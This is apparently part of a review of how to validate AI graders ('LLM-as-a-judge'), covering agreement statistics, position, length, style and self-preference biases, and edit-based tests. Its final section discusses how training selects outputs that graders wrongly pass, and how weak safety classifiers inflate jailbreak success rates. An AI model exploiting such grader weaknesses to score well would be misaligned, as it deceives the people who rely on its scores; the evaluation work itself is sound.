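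Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in quality between two chatbots grew. A grader that agrees with people when comparing a strong chatbot with a weak one may therefore agree with them much less often when comparing two similar versions of the same chatbot.

### Reruns, answer order and length

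Test-retest reliability is a grader's agreement with itself when it grades the same outputs again. Norman and colleagues measured it for most of their graders by having them grade each pair of answers three to five times. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0, and switched off caching so that the provider couldn't return a stored verdict. They summarised the results with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two sets of verdicts. They also measured the flip rate, which is how often the verdict changed when they swapped the two answers.

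| Grader | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Reported position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19% | 37% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12% | 22% | 0.125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18% | 16% | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 4% | 2% | 0.004 |

Qwen and MiniMax changed their verdicts about equally often on MT-Bench when the answers swapped places, but probably for different reasons. MiniMax was less consistent even on identical reruns, and its changed verdicts showed little bias toward either position. Qwen gave almost identical verdicts on every rerun, so its changes must come mostly from the order of the answers. Choosing a grader by test-retest reliability alone would mean choosing Qwen, which was the most repeatable grader but one of the least accurate on JudgeBench.

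The position-bias figures need to be read with care. Norman and colleagues show the grader every pair in both orders and define the bias as how far the share of verdicts for answer A is from 50%. When the grader prefers the same answer in both orders, each position gets one win. So if Qwen declared no ties and reversed its choice on 19% of pairs, its bias could be at most 0.095, about half the reported 0.192. Frequent ties or a different set of runs might explain the difference. The flip rates are safer evidence, and they still show that both Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash are highly repeatable but depend heavily on order.

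Judging each pair of answers in both orders partly corrects for position bias. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions twice and had GPT-4 compare the two similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. They then counted an answer as the winner only if it won in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. Randomising the order needs only one verdict per pair and spreads the bias evenly between two chatbots over many comparisons, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts. The medicines grader scores one reply at a time, so it has no order to swap, but it still needs reruns.

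Length bias, a preference for longer answers whatever their quality, appeared tiny. For all 21 graders, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one pairwise rubric. A correlation also can't separate length bias from the effect of quality. If the better answers in a benchmark tend to be longer, an unbiased grader should show a positive correlation, and a correlation near zero could mean that the grader penalizes length.

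A more direct test is to pad an answer without improving it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list to the start. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but the test would still work on a new grader.

Norman and colleagues turn their findings into a minimum validation protocol:

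1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and make it the headline figure.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the grader at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off, and report its test-retest reliability.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
5. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the grader reliable.

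The protocol requires few resources and would flag the problem with Qwen. Adding the flip rate would improve it, because the bias figure is in doubt. Step 3 should use the settings of the real evaluation. Earlier studies reviewed by Norman and colleagues found that graders repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1. The protocol sets no minimum kappa, so a grader could complete every step and still be too inaccurate to use. The three public benchmarks can't replace the developer's own labels, because none of them tests whether a grader can detect the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

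### How well people agree with one another

Evaluators compare the grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, because a kappa of 0.5 would be poor on a task where pharmacists nearly always agree but might be respectable on one where they often differ. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. The rates were 85% and 81% with ties excluded, and 66% and 63% with ties included.

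A grader can do better than people on a measure that treats people as correct. For example, if two pharmacists are each right 90% of the time on a pass-or-fail question and make independent errors, they will agree with each other on 82% of replies. A perfect grader would agree with each of them on 90%.

OpenAI made a similar comparison for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's. The automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The five-point difference is small, but we can't tell from it whether the grader's errors are random or systematic. A grader that is biased towards one model's style will shift the final score, even if its agreement rate is the same.

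For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians wrote criteria and GPT-4.1 decided whether each reply met them. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' using macro F1, which weights performance on met and unmet criteria equally, so a grader can't score well by calling every criterion met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and beat the average physician in five of seven themes. This is good evidence for using GPT-4.1 with those criteria, but a developer who changes the grader or the criteria needs to repeat the check.

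### Could the grader replace one of the annotators?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether using the grader is as good as recruiting another human annotator, after allowing for the grader's lower cost. The test needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 outputs.

Take three pharmacists, Asha, Ben and Carla. The test removes Carla and checks, for each reply, whether she or the grader better matches Asha and Ben. If Asha, Ben and the grader pass a reply that Carla fails, the grader wins. If Carla and the grader give the same verdict, they tie, and a tie counts in favour of both. The evaluator then calculates the share of replies on which the grader did at least as well as Carla and the share on which Carla did at least as well as the grader. The grader beats Carla if

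grader's share > Carla's share − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε represents the money and effort that the grader saves. The evaluator repeats the comparison for Asha and Ben, corrects for having run several tests, and counts how many annotators the grader beat. A winning rate of at least 0.5 is a pass, though Calderon and colleagues suggest a higher threshold when the stakes are high.

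The allowance lets a grader pass the test even if it is somewhat worse than a person, or, when the labels are unbalanced, even if it is useless. Suppose 10 of 100 replies are bad and every pharmacist catches all ten, but each pharmacist also wrongly fails four good replies, a different four each time. A program that passes every reply does worse than Carla on the ten bad replies, better on her four mistakes and the same on the other 86. It does at least as well as she does on 90% of the replies, and she does at least as well as it does on 96%. With an ε of 0.15, that difference is small enough for the program to count as beating all three pharmacists. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for imbalanced labels, and anyone testing a safety grader should use it or check specificity separately.

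A later version of the test is less vulnerable to this problem. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compares the agreement within a human panel to the agreement after the grader's verdict replaces one person's on each output. It measures both with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. In the pharmacy example, alpha would fall from 0.67 to about 0.29 with the pass-everything program as the grader. By default, the test allows disagreement (1 minus alpha) to grow by a tenth, so the program would fail because alpha could fall only to about 0.63.

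To allow for sampling error, the test repeatedly resamples the outputs and the human verdicts on them, and recalculates the change in alpha each time. The grader passes if the change stays within the allowance in about 95% or more of the draws. Unlike the original test, this one doesn't require the same people to rate every output, so it suits the labelling plan in the previous section, where fifteen pharmacists share the work and only 20 replies have ratings from all of them. About 100 outputs are often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgment for the grader to preserve.

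They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompting techniques for each grader, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure may be a little high, since trying five prompts gives a grader five chances to pass. A developer who picks a prompt this way should run the final test on new labels. Passing also depended heavily on the dataset, so a model's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

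### A grader that passed on human work and failed on model work

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, shows why the outputs used in such a test matter. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to grade long written solutions to legal cases. The grader was validated on 45 solutions, split equally among those written by people, by people using AI, and by models alone. Three of five reviewers graded each solution without knowing where it came from. The person who had written the case also graded the solution, but not blind.

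The grader did well on ordinary measures of agreement. Its scores correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76, and its kappa for pass/fail decisions was 0.60. Its scores typically differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points out of 100. The reviewers also differed a lot from each other, and their highest and lowest scores for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

Nagl and colleagues then used the single-expert version of the alternative annotator test, which checks whether the grader comes as close to the case author's score as each blind reviewer does. On human-written solutions the winning rate was 0.60, meaning that the grader passed against three of the five reviewers. On model-written solutions it was 0.00. The rate was lower on model-written solutions for all six grading models they tried. The benchmark is mainly meant to rank AI systems, so the grader failed on the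 kind of output it mostly has to grade.

The result is reason for caution, but the sample is too small to show how much worse the grader is on model-written work. There were only 15 model-written solutions, with three blind reviews each, so each of the five reviewers graded nine on average. With so few, even a grader as good as the reviewers could easily fail to beat any of them by a significant margin. The pass is no more certain, since the confidence interval around 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The case authors weren't blind, so their attitudes to AI may have affected the scores used as the standard.

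The grader's correlation with the blind reviewers fell to 0.64 on model-written solutions. Nagl and colleagues also found that agreement was weaker when a solution reached its outcome by a different route from the reference solution. The ranking of the AI systems seems more reliable than the individual grades. When five other models regraded the solutions, their rankings correlated with the original at 0.92 or higher, although this comparison wouldn't reveal an error that all six graders shared.

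### Separating the grader from the prompt and the test set

If a summary scores 4 out of 5 and then 3 after somebody fixes a typo in the grader's prompt, neither score can be taken purely as a measure of the summary. Item response theory, which exam boards use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, offers a way to estimate how much the prompt contributes. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave graders an original prompt and three trivial variations, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then fitted this model:

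P(score ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

The output's quality, θ, is the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own α, which measures how sharply it separates good outputs from bad, and its own threshold β for each score k. For example, if θ is 0.5, α is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0, the output has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If rewording the prompt moves that threshold to 0.5, the same output's chance falls to 50%.

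Choi and colleagues calculate two figures from the fitted model. The first is how much the spread of quality within each score varies between versions of the prompt, and they accept up to 10%. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in estimated quality that doesn't come from estimation error, and they look for at least 0.7. None of the seven graders met both standards on every criterion. For example, GPT-4o's scores for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries had a variation of 5% or 6%, but its scores for coherence reached 29%. Scores for images were much less stable. More detailed instructions generally made scores on conversations more stable, and finer rating scales tended to improve marginal reliability.

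The method can also suggest why a grader disagrees with people. On text, the graders' quality estimates rose with human scores, but the graders used the scale differently, which recalibration might fix. On some image tasks, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose, so the graders may have been assessing something else. These graders are now old, and their results may not carry over to newer ones. A more basic limitation is that the model infers θ from the grader's own scores. If every version of the prompt rewards citations, θ will partly measure citations, and only the comparison with human scores can reveal this.

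Older reliability statistics from classical test theory are easier to misread. They were developed for exams and are tempting because they often need no human labels. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the items in a yes-or-no checklist rank the answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Since a perfect grader would have received almost the same value, 0.52 can't be read as a measure of Claude's reliability.

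KR-20 depends largely on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, a grader with a constant 4.7% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.01 to 0.68 as the spread in quality varied. Two related statistics look like the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions but have a similar problem. For a perfect grader, one was only 0.54 to 0.68 and the other 0.75 to 0.85.

Zhu raises the same objection to Choi and colleagues, who take a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to grade. A grader may fall below that value only because the items in the test set are similar in quality. If estimation error has a variance of 0.2, reliability is 0.8 on a test set where true quality has a variance of 0.8, but 0.5 on one where it has a variance of 0.2.

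Zhu recommends computing any such statistic on the correct labels as well, and reporting the grader's error rates directly. The study covered only one grader, Claude, and had usable verdicts for only 13 questions, but the error rates were far more informative than KR-20. Claude accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. These figures exclude 30 of the 210 answers, for which Claude's output didn't contain ten readable verdicts. Counting every verdict on those answers as an error would raise the overall error rate from 4.7% to 18.3%, so evaluators should report unreadable verdicts too. Of the 85 errors on the remaining answers, 25 came from just five of the 130 checklist items, so the developer could start by rewriting those five.

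## Testing what the grader responds to

The developer could have found the flaw in the guideline-counting grader with two small edits. Adding "according to national guidelines" to a dangerous reply would make the grader pass it without making the advice any safer. If the developer changed "avoid ibuprofen" to "an occasional ibuprofen is fine" in a safe reply, the reply would become dangerous, but the grader would still pass it as long as the citation stayed.

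A valid grader has to get both kinds of edit right. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the target property alone, and should change when an edit alters the property enough to matter. This gives two figures:

invariance = harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged ÷ all harmless edits

responsiveness = meaningful edits that change the verdict ÷ all meaningful edits

Most research on graders' biases has measured only invariance, but a grader that always returns the same verdict has a perfect invariance of 1 and a responsiveness of 0. A grader that changes its verdict after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a responsiveness of 1, so averaging the two measures would give both graders 0.5. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) proves that any combination of the two values is possible. Evaluators therefore need to report both, because neither can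 be inferred from the other.

### One missing word in 50 claims

Suppose a grader checks whether one-sentence summaries of research claim more than the evidence supports. In one study, 200 office workers answered a survey, and those who took a daily walk reported sleeping slightly better. The workers chose whether to walk, so the walkers might have slept better anyway.

| Version | Claim | Expected verdict |
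|---|---|---|
| Correctly hedged | Daily walks may help office workers sleep better. | Pass |
| Overstated | Daily walks help office workers sleep better. | Fail |
| Harmless edit | Office workers may sleep better if they take daily walks. | Pass |

The developer shows the grader the evidence with one claim at a time, so that it can't compare the versions, and does the same for 49 other studies. These are invented results for the 50 pairs of hedged and overstated claims:

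| Hedged claim | Overstated claim | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 10 |
| Pass | Pass | 36 |
| Fail | Fail | 3 |
| Fail | Pass | 1 |

The grader's verdict changes in 11 of the 50 pairs, so its responsiveness is 22%. One of those changes is in the wrong direction, so the developer should also report that only 10 were correct. If the grader keeps its verdict on 47 of the 50 harmless edits, its invariance is 94%. That makes it look stable, even though it passes 37 of the 50 overstated claims.

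The 95% confidence interval for the share of correct changes runs from about 11% to 33%. Fifty pairs are enough to show that this grader usually overlooks a missing hedge, but too few to distinguish two graders whose shares differ by ten percentage points.

### Results for seven graders

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on seven graders across four domains. The target property was whether a claim goes further than its evidence. One model wrote the edits, and a model from a second family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited then independently decided which one, if either, claimed too much. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if the majority confirmed its intended effect, which left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones. The graders came from other model families, so none of them graded its own edits.

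Each grader gave a score on a scale, and Chen and colleagues set the cut-off that turned scores into verdicts. A cut-off that makes a grader react to more of the meaningful edits also tends to make it react to more of the harmless ones, so the researchers compared the graders at cut-offs where each had an invariance of at least 0.90. Invariance averaged 0.945 and responsiveness averaged 0.319, so the graders missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts.

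| Edit | What it changes | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Often" becomes "always" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the study | Strength | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |
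| Change the format, register or word order | Nothing that matters | 2.9–8.4% |

On average, the graders responded to 38% of edits that widened a claim's scope and 26% of edits that made it more certain (strength edits). All seven graders responded more often to scope edits, although for one the gap was only 0.003. The pattern does not hold for every type of edit. Removing a study's conditions counts as a strength edit, and the graders caught it more often than two of the scope edits. Chen and colleagues did not run an experiment to test the abstract's claim that pressure to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength.

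Responsiveness ranged from 9% for Llama 4 Scout to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama 4 Scout also tied for the highest invariance, so a developer who tested only for unwanted reactions might have chosen the least responsive of the seven graders. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its score for the same sentence only 41% of the time. Random variation can't explain most of its responsiveness, though, because such variation would also have changed its verdicts on harmless edits, and only 8% of those changed.

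All seven are small or inexpensive models, so the averages are weak evidence about the strongest current graders. The averages also cover only one property, and a grader that overlooks a missing "may" could still be good at spotting a dangerous drug interaction.

### What a program can predict without understanding the answers

Chen and colleagues suggest that benchmarks have hidden this weakness because surface features can predict many of their labels. To test this, they trained three simple predictors on public label sets. One used only the length of an answer, another used counts of features such as punctuation, digits, line breaks and hedging words, and the third used short sequences of characters. Each learned from part of a label set and predicted the rest. Random guessing would be right on 50% of pairs.

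| Label set | Pairs that surface features predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

Chen and colleagues found that surface features predicted 55% to 67% of the labels in four public sets that contain pairs of answers. They describe the range as covering five sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers, which surface features predicted barely better than chance.

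On MT-Bench, experts agreed with one another 81% of the time, excluding ties. Surface features alone therefore get more than half of the way from chance, which is 50%, to human agreement. A grader that agrees with people 85% of the time must be using more than these features, but its margin over them is far smaller than its margin over chance.

A predictable label can still be a good one. People may have voted for longer answers because those answers were better, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations on MT-Bench. Sequences of characters also carry some content, so the third predictor does use some information about meaning.

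Benchmark designers can also create a new cue while removing an old one. RewardBench limited the length of its preferred answers so that a grader couldn't succeed by favouring long ones. As a result, a grader that always chooses the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench, the least predictable of the four, instead includes every pair in several styles.

If a test set's labels can be predicted from certain cues, the grader that agrees with them most may be one that relies on those cues. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that graders differ in the features they favour, and warns that accuracy or correlation with human preferences can hide these differences. Three of its four graders had a length bias, but Skywork did not.

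The medicines developer can run the same check by trying to predict the pharmacists' labels from length, formatting and citations. If citations alone predict the labels as well as the grader does, the grader's agreement with the pharmacists is no evidence that it can judge pharmacology.

### Favouritism and better answers

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models preferred their own news summaries, and that the preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. Such a preference doesn't by itself show that a grader is biased, because its own model's answers may be the best.

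An evaluator can control for answer quality by comparing the grader's score with a trusted judgment of the same answer, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does. A generally lenient grader would still appear to favour its own answers, so the evaluator should calculate the same difference for other models' answers and compare the two. The difference can also be negative. *UDA* (2025) compared graders' scores for their own answers with other graders' scores and found gaps from −38% to +90% on a single benchmark.

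Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identify a less obvious problem. A model that got a question wrong will probably also struggle to grade answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer simply by guessing. They therefore took questions where the grader's answer was worse than a rival's, and measured how likely the grader was to choose its own answer anyway. They then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured the grader's choice again:

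self-preference = chance of choosing its own worse answer − chance of choosing another model's worse answer

| Grader and task | Chooses its own worse answer | Chooses another model's worse answer | Self-preference | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points | 129 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points | 59 |

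Without the second measurement, all three would look biased. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained after this correction. GPT-4's result, from a repeat of the 2024 summary experiment, suggests that the model didn't favour its own summaries at all. However, this result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were better.

Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. Two wrong answers can differ in how convincing they are, which could create or hide a preference. Roytburg and colleagues tried matching answers more closely, by using the same wrong answer or models of similar ability, and got similar results.

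Their graders are mostly old models, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model repeatedly chose 20 sentences from the same list of 200 as ingredients for a story, and all ten then graded the selections without knowing which model had made them. Since the models wrote no new text, the graders couldn't favour their own writing style.

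On a seven-point scale, GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points above other models', Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points above, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each grader, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, excluding two graders that gave nearly everything the same scores. Graders that lean in opposite directions can still average out to near zero, and a separate analysis of all ten graders found substantial differences between them.

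The graders rated selections labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. All ten graders gave higher scores to the selections labelled as their own. The effect was weaker on full research proposals, at about 0.2 points out of 10 for the overall score, and it reversed for feasibility.

The simplest precaution is to remove information about authorship from the grader's prompt. Anthropic can't easily do this for its index of AI-led research, because the prompt has to identify which work Claude did.

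Hiding the author may not prevent bias when the grader sees ordinary text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Google's Gemma models tended to overrate other Gemma models on HealthBench, and the 4B model overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama models showed no strong preference for their own family. The bias was comparatively small on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. A developer should therefore test the particular grader and rubric, using responses from related models as well as the grader's own.

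### Style against substance

Good presentation can also hide a weak answer. LLMBar, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether graders choose the better answer when the worse one looks convincing. Stronger models now do well on it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that GLM-5.1 chose the better answer in 90% of cases, compared with 46% for the very small Qwen3-1.7B.

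*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of style and substance by having DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making an idea sound grander or more confident. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information. Still others changed both, for example by describing a hollow idea in visionary language.

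They measured style bias as the average size of the difference between the scores of a restyled idea and a simple paraphrase. They also counted how often an idea with better substance outscored a worse version, and how often a strong idea in plain language outscored a weak one presented impressively. Some graders also received abstracts of related papers.

| Grader | Style bias | Better substance scored higher | Strong plain idea beat weak packaged idea |
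|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no papers | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no papers | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, papers chosen for each idea | 0.202 | 40% | 42% |
| OpenReviewer, papers from the same field | 0.078 | 0% | 0% |

OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had the least style bias in the table because it gave nearly everything the same score. DeepSeek became less biased but much worse at recognising substance when it received relevant papers. Qwen was the most affected by style but still the best at telling good ideas from bad.

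Across the four general-purpose graders and all three settings, the better idea scored higher only 50% of the time. Ties count as failures, so the other 50% includes equal scores as well as wrong choices, and the result doesn't necessarily mean the graders were guessing. The graders were also mostly small or older open models.

Telling the graders to consider the effect of style made little difference. A separate model, trained to identify the style and warn the graders about it, raised the 50% to 76%. With its warnings, strong plain ideas beat weak packaged ones 90% of the time, up from 55%, but style bias fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. When Ji and colleagues used a general-purpose model to write the warnings instead, style bias rose to 1.00, apparently because the graders overcorrected.

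### When an edit changes more than intended

Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which the evidence didn't support. In an early batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators said that about two thirds of the edits had changed how much the sentence claimed. The test would have counted a grader as unstable for correctly changing its verdict on those sentences.

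Rewriting the instructions didn't solve the problem. A program that rejected a list of such phrases cut the rate to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether extra detail changes a claim. Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of edit that added length, so their invariance of 0.945 covers only changes to format, register and word order.

Ji and colleagues' harmless edits had a milder version of this problem. For the most heavily promotional rewrites, reviewers thought the quality had stayed the same in only 82.5% of the pairs they checked, so even a perfect grader might change its scores for the rest.

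An edit can also change less than intended. Annotators confirmed only 246 of the 288 edits that Chen and colleagues meant to be meaningful. If the other 42 had stayed in the test and really changed nothing, a perfect grader's responsiveness would have been about 85%.

Letting a model approve the edits can make a grader look better than it is. An early version of the experiment kept an edit only if the checking model judged that it made the claim broader. In one check, the model rejected all 12 strength edits on the grounds that the changes in wording did not matter. This rule would have limited the test to changes that a model could already recognise.

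If a grader gives only pass-or-fail verdicts and already fails a reply about warfarin for not mentioning the interaction, adding a dangerous dose can't change the verdict. The medicines developer should therefore start with replies that both the pharmacists and the grader pass, and make one harmless and one dangerous edit to each. Three pharmacists should confirm the effect of every edit without knowing which version is the original. They need the rubric because rewriting a reply in technical language is harmless if the target property is correctness, but not if patients also have to understand the advice.

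## Testing the grader on red-team outputs and on systems trained to score well

Red teams and training runs can find grader errors that edit tests miss, because an edit test only checks features that somebody has thought of, such as citations or missing hedges. Red teams and training runs produce many outputs and keep the ones with the best scores, and some of those score well only because the grader is wrong about them.

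Suppose a red team collects 100,000 replies from a chatbot, and 100 of them are harmful. The grader flags 90 of the harmful replies, but it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. It grades 99% of all the replies correctly. But the red team reports only the flagged replies, and only 90 of those 1,089 (8%) are harmful. Overall accuracy is high because most of the replies are easy to grade, and reporting only the flagged replies leaves the easy ones out.

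Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Many red-team evaluations count a request as a success if the grader flags any of the replies to it. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false flag among n independent harmless replies is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 10% for 10 replies, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100. An evaluation that makes 100 attempts per request could therefore report a 63% success rate against a chatbot that never gave a harmful reply. The real figure would normally be lower, because replies to the same request usually resemble one another. If the grader's errors all fell on the same 1% of requests, extra attempts would not raise the reported success rate above 1%.

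Training repeatedly selects for outputs that the grader wrongly passes, while a red team's search selects for outputs that it wrongly flags. Each kind of error therefore becomes more common than it was in the sample the developer used to validate the grader.

### Four safety graders on 6,642 flagged replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint, compared safety graders with people on replies of this kind. The researchers collected replies to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, using four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some replies came from plain prompting and others from four attack methods, at least two of which use a grader's verdicts to choose or improve their outputs.

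A grader called StrongREJECT screened the replies, and people labelled only the ones it flagged as harmful. They scored each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or higher as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired annotators for the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them.

Of the 6,642 replies StrongREJECT flagged, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so it was wrong about 78% of them. (The paper swaps the percentages, printing 78% harmful and 22% harmless.) The researchers controlled how many replies came from each model and method, so 78% isn't StrongREJECT's general error rate.

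They then tested four other graders (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of the replies. Half the replies for each pairing of model and method were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The graders' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the replies. With plain prompting, HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the largest Gemma model.

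A different cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" wouldn't have helped much. The researchers checked this with the AUC, the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance level. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack method. The average of the four graders' scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

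The title is more pessimistic than the evidence supports. StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals, which are by far the most common replies and the easiest to grade. If a grader correctly grades 900 refusals but only 55 of 100 other replies, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. The high agreement in earlier studies and the near-chance accuracy here can therefore both be correct. The near-chance accuracy matters more for a red team's success rate, which depends on the flagged replies.

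All the harmless replies passed the screening because StrongREJECT wrongly scored them as harmful, so a grader with similar weaknesses was bound to do badly on them. The screening also removed harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't show how much harm the graders overlook. The annotators judged whether a reply complied with the request and ignored whether its instructions would work, so a grader that checked for usable instructions would score lower for applying a different definition.

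All four graders are open models specialised for safety, and HarmBench's classifier is built on Llama 2. None is a 2026 frontier model. The result is a strong reason to test a newer grader on attack outputs, but it doesn't predict how that grader will do.

### Multiplying the success rate by precision

A grader's precision is the share of its flagged replies that really are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses it to correct each attack method's success rate:

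corrected rate = share of requests with a flagged reply × precision

In the case the paper illustrates, this reversed the ranking. Best-of-N, which can draw up to 10,000 replies per request, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. These invented figures show how that can happen:

| Method | Requests with a flagged reply | Precision | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
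| Many replies per request | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| One reply per request | 50% | 60% | 30% |

However, the correction may lower the rate too much, because it assumes each request has a single flagged reply, and a method that samples heavily may have several. If each request in the top row had five flagged replies with independent errors, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The corrected rate would be about 60%, and the method would rank first again. But if the grader had made the same mistake about all five, the rate would still be 18%. The paper acknowledges part of this problem and recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

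The most reliable solution is for people to read the flagged replies and count the requests with at least one confirmed harmful reply. If there are too many to read, they can read a random sample from each method. The grader's precision on one method's replies shouldn't be used to correct another method's success rate, because the difference in precision changed the ranking. A full correction also has to include the harmful replies that the grader missed, which precision doesn't count.

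Even with a perfect grader, two success rates are comparable only if they count success in the same way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The researchers had used the best of 392 replies to each request for the first method, but a single reply for the second.

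### Red-teaming and fixed prompts

A fixed-prompt evaluation sends the same list of prompts to every system, usually once each. It takes little effort to repeat and makes systems easier to compare, but it can miss failures that appear only occasionally or only when someone looks for them.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example that needs no special skill from the red team. An earlier study had sent 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, with one reply to each, and reported that 31% succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies to each of the same prompts at a high temperature and counted a prompt as successful if their grader flagged any of the 50, which raised the success rate to 83%. The two studies used different graders, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but a single reply is evidently a poor guide to what the model might say over many conversations.

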